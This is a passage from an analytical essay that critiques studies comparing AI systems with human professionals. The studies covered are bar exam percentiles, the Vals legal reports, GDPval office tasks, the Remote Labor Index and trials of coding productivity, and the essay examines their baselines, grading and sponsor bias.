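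The dispute is about GPT-4's percentile. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, so Katz and colleagues used an unofficial conversion chart from a recent exam. In a footnote to their draft paper, they wrote that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on that chart. OpenAI put the figure in its launch announcement, and newspapers and law professors repeated it. The chart came from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and February scores are much lower. The median was about 264 points in February and 282 in July.

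Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile for other groups:

| People GPT-4 is compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom row follows from the one above it. Of every 100 first-time test-takers, about 31 score below 270 and fail. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, including those 31, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48th, which in his conversion table corresponds to a score of 300.)

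GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but its percentile rank falls by half when it is compared with people qualified to practise instead of people retaking the exam. Readers can tell whether the model could pass by comparing its score with the pass mark, without using percentiles, and can compare it with new lawyers by using the bottom row. It is hard to think of a question for which the February group is the right comparison.

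The figures in the lower rows are less certain than they look because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution and estimated its spread from New York's pass rate. The July figure requires fewer assumptions because it comes from an official chart. Nobody benefits from scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile among people who passed is weak evidence of being a better lawyer.

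Katz and Bommarito stood by their 90th-percentile estimate. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called it conservative because it left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither argument addresses the people who had failed in July.

The essay scores are also open to question. Two of the authors graded the written answers, initially without blinding, and compared them with sample answers that state examiners had published as good. Official graders use a detailed rubric and train on the same set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues replied that they had marked conservatively and that peers who read selected answers gave the same marks or higher. They also published all the answers and grades, so readers can mark the essays again. Only very generous grading could turn a fail into a pass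 by 27 points, but an error of a few points could noticeably change a percentile.

Martínez's experiments show that Katz and colleagues could have got a higher score from GPT-4 than they did. The model got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given worked examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on that half of the exam. Katz and colleagues' result lies between the two. A team determined to make the model look as good as possible would have worked harder on the prompts, so the inflated percentile looks more like the result of a careless choice of comparison group than part of a plan.

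### The Vals reports

By 2025 law firms could choose from dozens of AI products, but most of the performance figures came from the sellers. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, tried to provide an alternative by using tasks supplied by a group of law firms, so that buyers rather than sellers controlled the task pool. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes the first report, for which Vals AI tested four products on up to seven tasks, using more than 500 samples of legal work.

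The lawyers in the human baseline came from Cognia Law, a legal services provider, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Unusually, they did not know they were taking part in a study and received the assignments as ordinary client requests. People who know they are competing with a machine may try harder than usual or give up sooner, and this design avoids both problems.

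The best AI product beat the lawyers on most tasks. Harvey, from a start-up of the same name, scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents. The lawyers won at redlining (marking changes to a contract), with 79.7%, and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, by 70.1% to 55.2%.

But each seller chose which tasks to enter, and only one entered the EDGAR task. Sellers probably avoided tasks they expected to do badly on, so the missing scores would probably be lower than the published ones. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel, formerly Casetext's product, in four tasks. It advertises in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on all four. This can't be true of writing chronologies, where the lawyers scored 80.2% and no product scored higher. The 10 points may be CoCounsel's average lead across the four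 tasks. CoCounsel also has no score for the two tasks the lawyers won.

An automated system scored answers against a key that listed only correct ones, so a refusal and an invented answer both received zero. Each refusal therefore lowered the score of a product called Vincent AI, which sometimes declined to answer because it lacked enough information. Vals AI nevertheless praised this behaviour, and most lawyers would prefer a refusal to an invented answer.

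Elevate, a company that sells legal services and technology, criticised the report for leaving out details of its method, but directed more of its criticism at the coverage. Elevate's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025) noted that the report was presented as only a "vibe check" on legal AI, while commentators announced that AI was better than lawyers.

### Legal research, with libraries allowed

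The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, appeared in October 2025 and corrected some of these weaknesses. Six law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers and sources. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

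A single US law firm supplied the lawyers. They had two weeks and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI, so they worked under much more realistic conditions than the doctors in Microsoft's first study. They still scored only 69%, while the four AI products, one of which was ordinary ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%. The products lost marks for technical failures, which a seller running its own test might have excluded.

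Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) questioned the lawyers' motivation, because they had no strong reason to spend a long time on each answer and no supervising partner to send weak work back. The test does differ from a large firm in these ways, although many lawyers work without close supervision. Paying part of the fee only for good answers would have helped to show whether motivation affected the lawyers' results.

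Marking against the reference answers also favoured detailed explanations. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The reference answer covered the general rule, its exceptions and several court cases. The AI products' detailed explanations scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers scored 18% for a short answer about the definition in the FTC Act and one court ruling, which the graders did not consider authoritative. The lawyers deserved to lose some of those marks, but Vals AI accepts that their briefer, more commercial style may have lowered their scores throughout. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products.

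Another question asked about the remedies in California when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers scored 100% and the AI products between 3% and 80%. The lawyers recognised that the question was about selling securities, while AI products thought it was about real estate or missed the right part of the law. The lawyers did better overall on four of the 10 types of question, especially where the context was unclear.

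Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. The AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. Together these figures imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the published overall scores differ by only 5 to 9. Perhaps the larger margins compare the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question, which would inflate the AI's lead in the same way as publishing the best of several versions. Until someone explains the difference, the overall scores are safer to quote.

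Vals AI disclosed that it had a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. It also let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one large seller withdrew after taking part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* observed that all the market leaders were missing, so the results can't show how well the most widely used research products perform. They are better evidence that some AI products can outscore lawyers on questions like these, since ChatGPT did so without any special legal database.

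### Thirty drafting tasks

*Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, a September 2025 study by Anna Guo and four colleagues at LegalBenchmarks.ai, also compared AI with lawyers. According to LawSites, the researchers gave 30 real drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of 10 years' experience. Automated scoring and expert reviewers determined whether each draft was reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate. HumanSignal, a technology company, provided the human evaluation platform, but LawSites does not name a funder. Guo and one of her co-authors also graded answers for the second Vals report, so the two studies are not fully independent.

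The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the AI tools, with reliable drafts on 22 of 30 tasks (73.3%). The best lawyer had 21 (70%).

The AI tools averaged 57%, practically the same as the lawyers. If all 13 tools had a true reliability of 57%, chance would typically move each score up or down by about 9 points on 30 tasks. The best of 13 independent scores would then average around 72% and the worst around 42%. The actual scores ranged from 44% to 73.3%, so luck alone could have produced nearly all of the spread. The tools did the same tasks, which probably makes their errors similar and leaves more room for real differences between them. Still, the study better supports the conclusion that AI drafts about as reliably as these lawyers than the conclusion that the best AI beats the best lawyer.

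In high-risk tasks, specialised legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of their drafts and general AI tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. For example, AI tools warned that a penalty clause might be unenforceable in New York. The lawyers may have missed the risk, or they may have assumed that whoever asked for a clause just wanted the clause, and would have mentioned the risk in conversation, which the test did not include. Asking them afterwards whether they saw any risks would have distinguished the two explanations.

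Published criticism focused on another part of the study, a survey in which 97% of lawyers said they used generative AI. National Law Review's *Behind the 97%* (2025) pointed out that the survey had only 72 respondents, recruited through direct outreach, LinkedIn and a professional network. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that lawyers who already used AI may have been more willing to reply. *Behind the 97%* called the comparison with lawyers valuable and did not object that it had only 30 tasks.

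Sellers have since begun to judge answers by more than a simple key. Thomson Reuters (2026) argued in August that a test which checks only whether an answer mentions the right legal standard can't show whether the answer applies that standard to the facts. The company has attorneys judge whether the whole answer is fit for professional use. Adams had made much the same point about LawGeex eight years earlier. The Stanford study of contract law, also from 2026, avoided the problem by having professors choose between two answers instead of marking them against a key.

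### Tests that the sellers did not control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already used an appeals process to deal with mistakes in an answer key. From 2006 to 2011, its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) included a Legal Track, which tested methods of searching very large collections for documents relevant to lawsuits. Companies and universities took part, but the organisers supplied the documents and the requests. In the interactive version, a senior lawyer defined what counted as relevant to each request, and the teams could ask the lawyer questions. Human reviewers then labelled a sample of the documents. A team that thought a label was wrong could appeal, and the senior lawyer made the final decision.

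Appeals correct errors like the one in the earlier example, where a lawyer lost marks for finding real problems that the key had missed. They work best when both sides can appeal, but a seller with money at stake will probably challenge every doubtful mark, while a lawyer paid for an afternoon's work has no reason to. TREC also barred participants from making advertising claims based on their results, which would have prevented much of the publicity around the LawGeex and Vals studies.

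Even this design did not remove every conflict of interest. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used the track's 2009 results to compare software-assisted review with manual review. They examined two software-assisted teams that had done well, one of which Cormack had led, and found that these teams had much higher F-measures than the manual reviewers. However, Cormack had not chosen the documents or defined relevance, so his stake in the result could affect fewer decisions than LawGeex's could.

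In a trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work overall and helped them work faster on most of the tasks. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more invented material, while those who used Vincent AI invented about as much as students without AI.

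Because people wrote all the answers, differences in style between humans and machines probably distorted this comparison less than the others. The students were not yet lawyers, and experienced lawyers might gain less. But the trial tested whether the tool helps people work faster and better, which scoring the tool's own answers against a key cannot show. In the first Vals report, Vincent had outscored the lawyers on only three of the six tasks it was entered in, and a firm that looked only at those scores might have rejected a tool that could help its junior staff.

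## Office work: blinded judges choosing between two deliverables

Much office work has no answer key, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes a sales forecast or a training manual good. For GDPval, OpenAI therefore had professionals choose between two finished pieces of work, one by a person and one by an AI model. Judges can consider qualities that a key would miss, but appearance can also influence their choice.

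### Who wrote the tasks

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Its main results come from the 220 tasks, five per occupation, that OpenAI released. The occupations include software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges, recreation workers and police supervisors. OpenAI counted even these as mostly digital under its 60% rule. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a nursing care plan as an example of a work product. A model that writes care plans as well as nurses do has matched them on paperwork, which is only part of nursing.

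The released GDPval tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, but only 208 (14%) of 1,470 more specific tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues say in their abstract that GDPval covers most work activities, and they put the lower figure in an appendix.

The professional who wrote each request also supplied the reference files and produced the human deliverable. In one published example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to reserving club accommodation. One attached file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots, so the job is mainly to arrange them in a clear, attractive PDF. At work, the concierge might have to find out the steps first.

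This arrangement also gave the professionals an advantage, because people who write their own assignment know exactly what it requires. Reviewers checked each task five times on average and the writers revised it between checks, which may have improved their deliverables as well as their requests. The AI could not ask questions or revise its work after feedback. A second professional who received only the request and the files would have been a fairer baseline.

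### How the judges chose

Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and decided whether the AI's work was better than, as good as, or worse than the human's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The paper's authors didn't write or grade any deliverables, and the professionals' pay didn't depend on how well the models did.

The headline figure counts ties in the AI's favour, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts only wins by default when it republishes the scores.

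Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each output, for a total of 1,980 judgments per model. For a score near 48%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points if all the judgments are independent, and 3.4 if the nine judgments on each task always agree. The true standard error is between these two values. Each occupation has only five released tasks, so the win rates for individual occupations, such as lawyers or nurses, are much less reliable.

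### The ranking and what it reveals

In September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came second. OpenAI helped its rivals by running Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, which handled files better than the programming interfaces did. A company that wanted its own model to win could easily have used the programming interfaces instead and called this equal treatment.

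Patwardhan and colleagues described GPT-5 slightly more favorably than their data supported. They credited it with particular strength in following instructions, and Claude with strength in appearance. Yet in their breakdown of why models lost, failures to follow instructions account for 10.0% of GPT-5's outputs and 8.5% of Claude's.

None of this rules out a bias towards AI in general. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models matched or outperformed experts in "just over half" of the tasks, right after giving the figure of 47.6%. They later changed this to "just under half". OpenAI's announcement was correct from the start, so the error was probably a slip, but authors are less likely to notice a slip that suits them. Axios' headline, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), was even stronger, although the best model lost 52.4%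 of its comparisons. Patwardhan told Axios that GDPval was a key way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's long-term goal. OpenAI therefore has a reason beyond sales to welcome high scores against professionals.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. By the time Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at a conference that year, the best model had reached about 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave the following percentages of wins or ties:

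| Model | Developer | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 67.3% |

OpenAI's models now led, and even the lowest score in the table was well above the top score of 2025. Most of the rise probably reflects better models, but training for this kind of test may have contributed. In 2025 OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and it did. Such training can improve a model's work on office documents more than its work on the rest of an office job.

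OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's next-generation model as state of the art in professional work, but this time OpenAI reported no GDPval result, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. OpenAI may have decided that a test on which models score 85% is no longer informative, or the result may have been disappointing. Outsiders can't tell which, because the developer chooses which scores to release.

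Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a more recent ranking, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the three are practically level. The scale's fixed point is another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so the ranking can help a buyer choose between models but doesn't show how any of them compares with a professional.

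### Looks and content

Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint files, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text. GPT-5's was 22% for plain text and 36% for Excel. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggested that neat layout swayed the graders even when the content was no better, an advantage that plain text removes.

That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks also differed in occupation and type of work. Perhaps these tasks, such as replying to a customer, suited people better. To find out, researchers could convert a sample of both Claude's and the professionals' PDFs and slides to plain text and have new graders judge them. If Claude's win rate stayed near 46%, layout would not be the explanation.

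The mix of formats had a large effect on Claude's overall score. PDFs, Excel files and miscellaneous formats made up over 80% of deliverables. If half had been plain text, and Claude's win rates for each format had stayed the same, its overall score would have been about 31% instead of 47.6%. Good layout is part of office work, and a client who pays for a presentation wants it to look professional. But a judge who has an hour notices a crooked chart more easily than a wrong assumption in one row of a spreadsheet.

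Formatting can also reveal who made a file. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDFs until OpenAI's staff wrote a prompt that made it check its work. A grader who had seen a few of these PDFs would soon recognise the next one. Graders who dislike AI might then mark it down, and those impressed by AI might be generous, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. OpenAI could have measured the bias by asking graders, after each decision, which deliverable they thought a person had made.

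### How far graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgment as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged over pairs of judgments. By this measure, human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. That is well above chance but far from unanimous, since graders who chose at random and seldom called ties would agree about 50% of the time.

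Disagreement among graders pulls a model's score towards 50%. Suppose one deliverable in each pair is better and graders independently pick the wrong one 18% of the time, which would produce roughly the observed agreement. A model whose work is better in 30% of pairs would then score 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18, or about 37%, and one whose work is better in 70% would score about 63%. Careless judging would therefore have raised most models' scores in 2025, when they usually lost, and would lower the scores of the stronger models of 2026.

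OpenAI also asked other experts to re-examine the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. They preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of these cases and rated 29% of its versions bad or catastrophic (about 3% catastrophic). The rest, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker than the human's. OpenAI did not report a similar review of GPT-5's wins, some of which would presumably have turned into losses. A review of the losses alone can only make the model look better. It also doesn't show whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes more or less often than GPT-5 does.

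### The automated grader

If each comparison takes an hour, paying graders OpenAI's minimum of $40 an hour for 1,980 judgments would cost at least $79,000 per model. OpenAI therefore trained a version of GPT-5 to predict which deliverable experts would prefer, and let outsiders use it. The automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5 points below the 71% agreement between humans. But chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so the automated grader's margin over chance was 16 points, about three quarters of the humans' 21.

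The automated grader agreed least with the experts on work by strong OpenAI models, and it may have favoured answers like its own. Microsoft's model judge raises the same concern, but bias matters more here because GPT-5 and Claude were fairly close, whereas Microsoft's system led the doctors by over 60 points. The grader also could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access and could run only one programming language.

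OpenAI recommends human graders and doesn't treat the automated grader as a full substitute. Using the automated grader to choose between drafts of a prompt seems reasonable, but announcing that one developer's model has overtaken another's, or that AI has overtaken accountants, would require checking its grades against a fresh sample of human judgments.

### A hundred times faster, or 12%

OpenAI's announcement reported that models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures leave out the time people spend checking and correcting the work. Patwardhan and colleagues included the review time in the scenario mentioned earlier, in which an expert tries the model first and redoes the task if the result is poor:

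time with AI = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and reviewing a model's output took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the expert reviews its output and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without GPT-5. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than without AI.

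Better models increase the speedup, but the time spent on review limits it. With a success rate of 85% and the same times, the expert would be about 2.3 times as fast, and even a perfect model could not raise this above 3.6 unless the expert checked its work less thoroughly. The calculation slightly understates the AI's benefit because it leaves out the time managers spend reviewing people's work. But it also assumes that reviewers catch every bad result, and it ignores the harm from serious mistakes that get through.

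OpenAI is fairly open about GDPval's other limits. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are few, precisely specified and limited to a single attempt, and they warn against using the results to make premature claims about job replacement or to guide hiring and firing. The announcement gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right document to write. OpenAI plans more interactive versions.

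### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on 240 complete projects, including animated videos, architectural plans, product designs and computer games. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers finished work from past jobs along with the original instructions and files. Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether it was at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

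In autumn 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Those projects were cheaper than average, so they accounted for only 1.2% of the total cost of the freelancers' work. A non-expert could have spotted many of the failures, such as corrupt files or a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

GPT-5 took part in both tests, which allows a more direct comparison than setting Claude's 47.6% against Manus's 2.5%:

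| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the human work | Professionals recreate tasks from their jobs | Freelancers sell finished projects |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Common deliverables | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Do judges know which work is human? | Not officially | Yes |
| Average judging time | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
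| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Scores on each test depend heavily on the threshold for success. By the second set of experts' ratings, no more than about 18% of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables were unfit for use (29% of the 61% that graders did not prefer). If OpenAI had asked only whether an employer could use the work, GPT-5 would have scored above 80%. So a stricter definition of success is unlikely to be the main reason it scored 1.7% on the freelance projects. The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap, since GPT-5 was much better at producing reports and spreadsheets than at making animations or floor plans and checking how they looked.

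Neither test is a fair sample of all computer work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, which is work on the parts of software that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. Excluding it probably lowered the AI scores, since AI was already good at programming. They also excluded tutoring, project management and other work that depends on talking to people, which probably raised the scores. Their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

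Choosing tasks by economic value is also disputed. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that selecting tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because AI will earn most of its first trillion dollars in a few specialised fields. They test models on chip design, trading and similar work, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. They have their own test to promote, but their reasoning is sound for tracking the most advanced models. GDPval's selection is more useful for comparing AI with ordinary office workers.

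### Judging against a visible human reference

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which deliverable was the freelancer's, because they used it as the standard. Using it this way can count against an AI whose interpretation of the instructions is reasonable but differs from the freelancer's. The freelancers had probably also sold the researchers some of their better work. These biases hardly matter when an agent submits an empty file, but they could decide many cases once the AI's work is nearly as good as a person's.

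The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), because both would reject nearly everything. Agreement was more informative when evaluators compared two AI deliverables and chose either one or a tie. They agreed in 56.9% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect that as the AI's work improves, evaluators will agree less often on whether a project succeeds. They suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

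They also audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success, to keep false successes out of their estimate of cost savings. OpenAI did the reverse when it rechecked GPT-5's losses. Both teams had sensible reasons, but checking only successes or only failures can shift a score in one direction, so the same auditors should examine a random sample of both.

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which made the index, don't sell the agents it tests, but they have other interests. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers, and a test that shows what their models cannot do may help it find customers. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and it is less clear which result would suit it. The researchers tested GPT-5 with both Scale AI's own software for operating a computer and another program, and reported the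 better result as its main score (1.7% instead of 0.8%), so they didn't simply choose whatever made AI look worst.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The previous autumn's score of 2.5% was therefore a poor guide to what AI could do a year later, although it may have been accurate at the time. Training on leaked answers probably doesn't explain the rise, because the researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private.

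A second freelancer would not score 100% against the first, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that the AI is less than half as good as a freelancer. Two equally good freelancers would beat each other equally often, so each would win or tie at least 50% of the time. The exact figure depends on how often evaluators judge the two pieces of work equally good. Mazeika and colleagues could measure it by hiring new freelancers to do a sample of the same projects and submitting their work to the evaluators as if it came from an AI. Claude Fable 5.2 would be fairly close to the new freelancers if they scored 55%, but far behind if they scored 90%.

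## Coding: timed trials and programming contests

Code is easier to check than a contract or a training manual, because a computer can run it and show whether it works. Researchers who study programmers have therefore concentrated on how long the work takes. They usually decide at random when a programmer may use an AI tool, but a person does the job either way. These trials measure how much the tool helps, and the time saved, whether large or small, doesn't show whether the AI could have done the job alone.

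### Two trials with opposite results

GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, hosts programmers' code and sells Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as they type. In spring 2022, two researchers from GitHub, one from Microsoft and one from MIT hired 95 freelance programmers and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* describes this result as "55.8% faster", which understates the difference, because the Copilot group took 55.8% less time and was therefore about 2.3 times as fast.

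Three years later METR got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real jobs, such as fixing bugs, on open-source projects. They then decided at random, for each job, whether the developer could use AI. The jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

| | GitHub's trial | METR's trial |
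|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Staff of GitHub, Microsoft and MIT | METR, a nonprofit |
| AI tools | Copilot in 2022 | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, in 2025 |
| Sample | 95 freelancers | 16 developers with an average of five years on their projects |
| Work | One short task, the same for everyone | 246 of the developers' own tasks, averaging two hours |
| What chance decided | Which people had AI | Which tasks allowed AI |
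| Time measure | Timestamps, until the code passed a set of tests | Developers' own reports, including changes after review |
| Result with AI | 55.8% less time | 19% more time |
| Participants' estimate afterwards | A gain of about 35% | 20% less time |

Participants misjudged the effect in both trials. GitHub's freelancers underestimated their gain, while METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Outside experts who read METR's plan also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. Surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains are therefore weak evidence, regardless of who funds them.

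GitHub's timestamps are more trustworthy than METR's self-reports, although METR could check many of the self-reports against screen recordings. But GitHub's average times include only the people who finished, who were 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. If the people who gave up were mostly slow, leaving them out made Copilot look less useful than it was.

Becker and colleagues objected that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models learn from. GitHub's choice was defensible because times are easy to compare when everyone does the same short task. METR's choice favoured people working without AI. Its developers' projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions, and the developers already knew much of what an AI would have had to work out. Only 44% of the developers had used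 Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that many of these were specific to the setting and that AI might well help elsewhere.

GitHub, which sells the tool it tested, found a large benefit, while METR, a nonprofit, found a loss. The trials also differed in task, participants, AI tools and time measure, any of which could account for part of the gap, so the contrast doesn't by itself demonstrate sponsor bias. Better AI can't explain GitHub's more favorable result, because METR tested the newer tools. To isolate the sponsor's influence, GitHub and METR would each have to run both tasks with both kinds of programmer.

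Other trials suggest that the task matters a good deal. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested Google's own AI features on 96 of its engineers, using a complex task like those they do at work. They estimated that AI saved about 21% of the time, with a wide margin of error. ANZ, a bank that uses Copilot but doesn't sell it, reported a gain of 42% on programming tasks, according to *Dear Diary* (2024). That falls between Google's 21% and the 56% GitHub found when it tested its own tool. The bank had reason to hope for a good result because it had adopted Copilot, but it had less to gain than GitHub from a high figure.

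GitHub's figure was soon used to support broader claims than one JavaScript task could justify. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), co-written by GitHub's then chief executive, describes the task correctly but under the heading "Generative AI redefines developer productivity". It then makes a case for wider economic gains.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

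METR believes the true savings were larger, because its trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

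Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, for a total saving of 6.2 of 20 hours, or 31%. If the programmer withholds the three tasks AI helps with most, the trial will find a saving of only 10%. METR had no coding tool to sell and no wish to make AI look bad, but its method still probably understated what the tools could do.

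Some of this bias may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe neatly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the second trial, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall. Assumptions that deliberately favoured AI raised the overall estimate to 20%, which is a useful upper guess, but nobody can recover the missing tasks from the data.

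METR has since run a trial that gave everyone the same task and a randomly assigned AI model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Under this design, participants don't have to work without AI and can't withhold tasks. However, it compares one AI model with another, so it can't show how either model's users compare with programmers who have no AI.

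Researchers may soon face the same difficulty when they test doctors and lawyers. Once most of these professionals use AI every day, a test that bans it will measure how they perform when working in an unfamiliar way. Microsoft's and Vals AI's bans on AI for human participants were reasonable in 2025, but such bans will make the human baseline less realistic every year.

### How METR times people

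METR also compares AI with people more directly, through an estimate called a **time horizon**. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR recruits contractors with experience in software and related fields and times them on tasks with checkable answers. It takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Then it runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

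chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the AI's time horizon, and *b* controls how fast the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 0.7, the AI succeeds on about 81% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 19% of 64-hour tasks. The formula doesn't include the AI's own speed. Because the AI fails at half of eight-hour tasks, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can replace someone for a working day.

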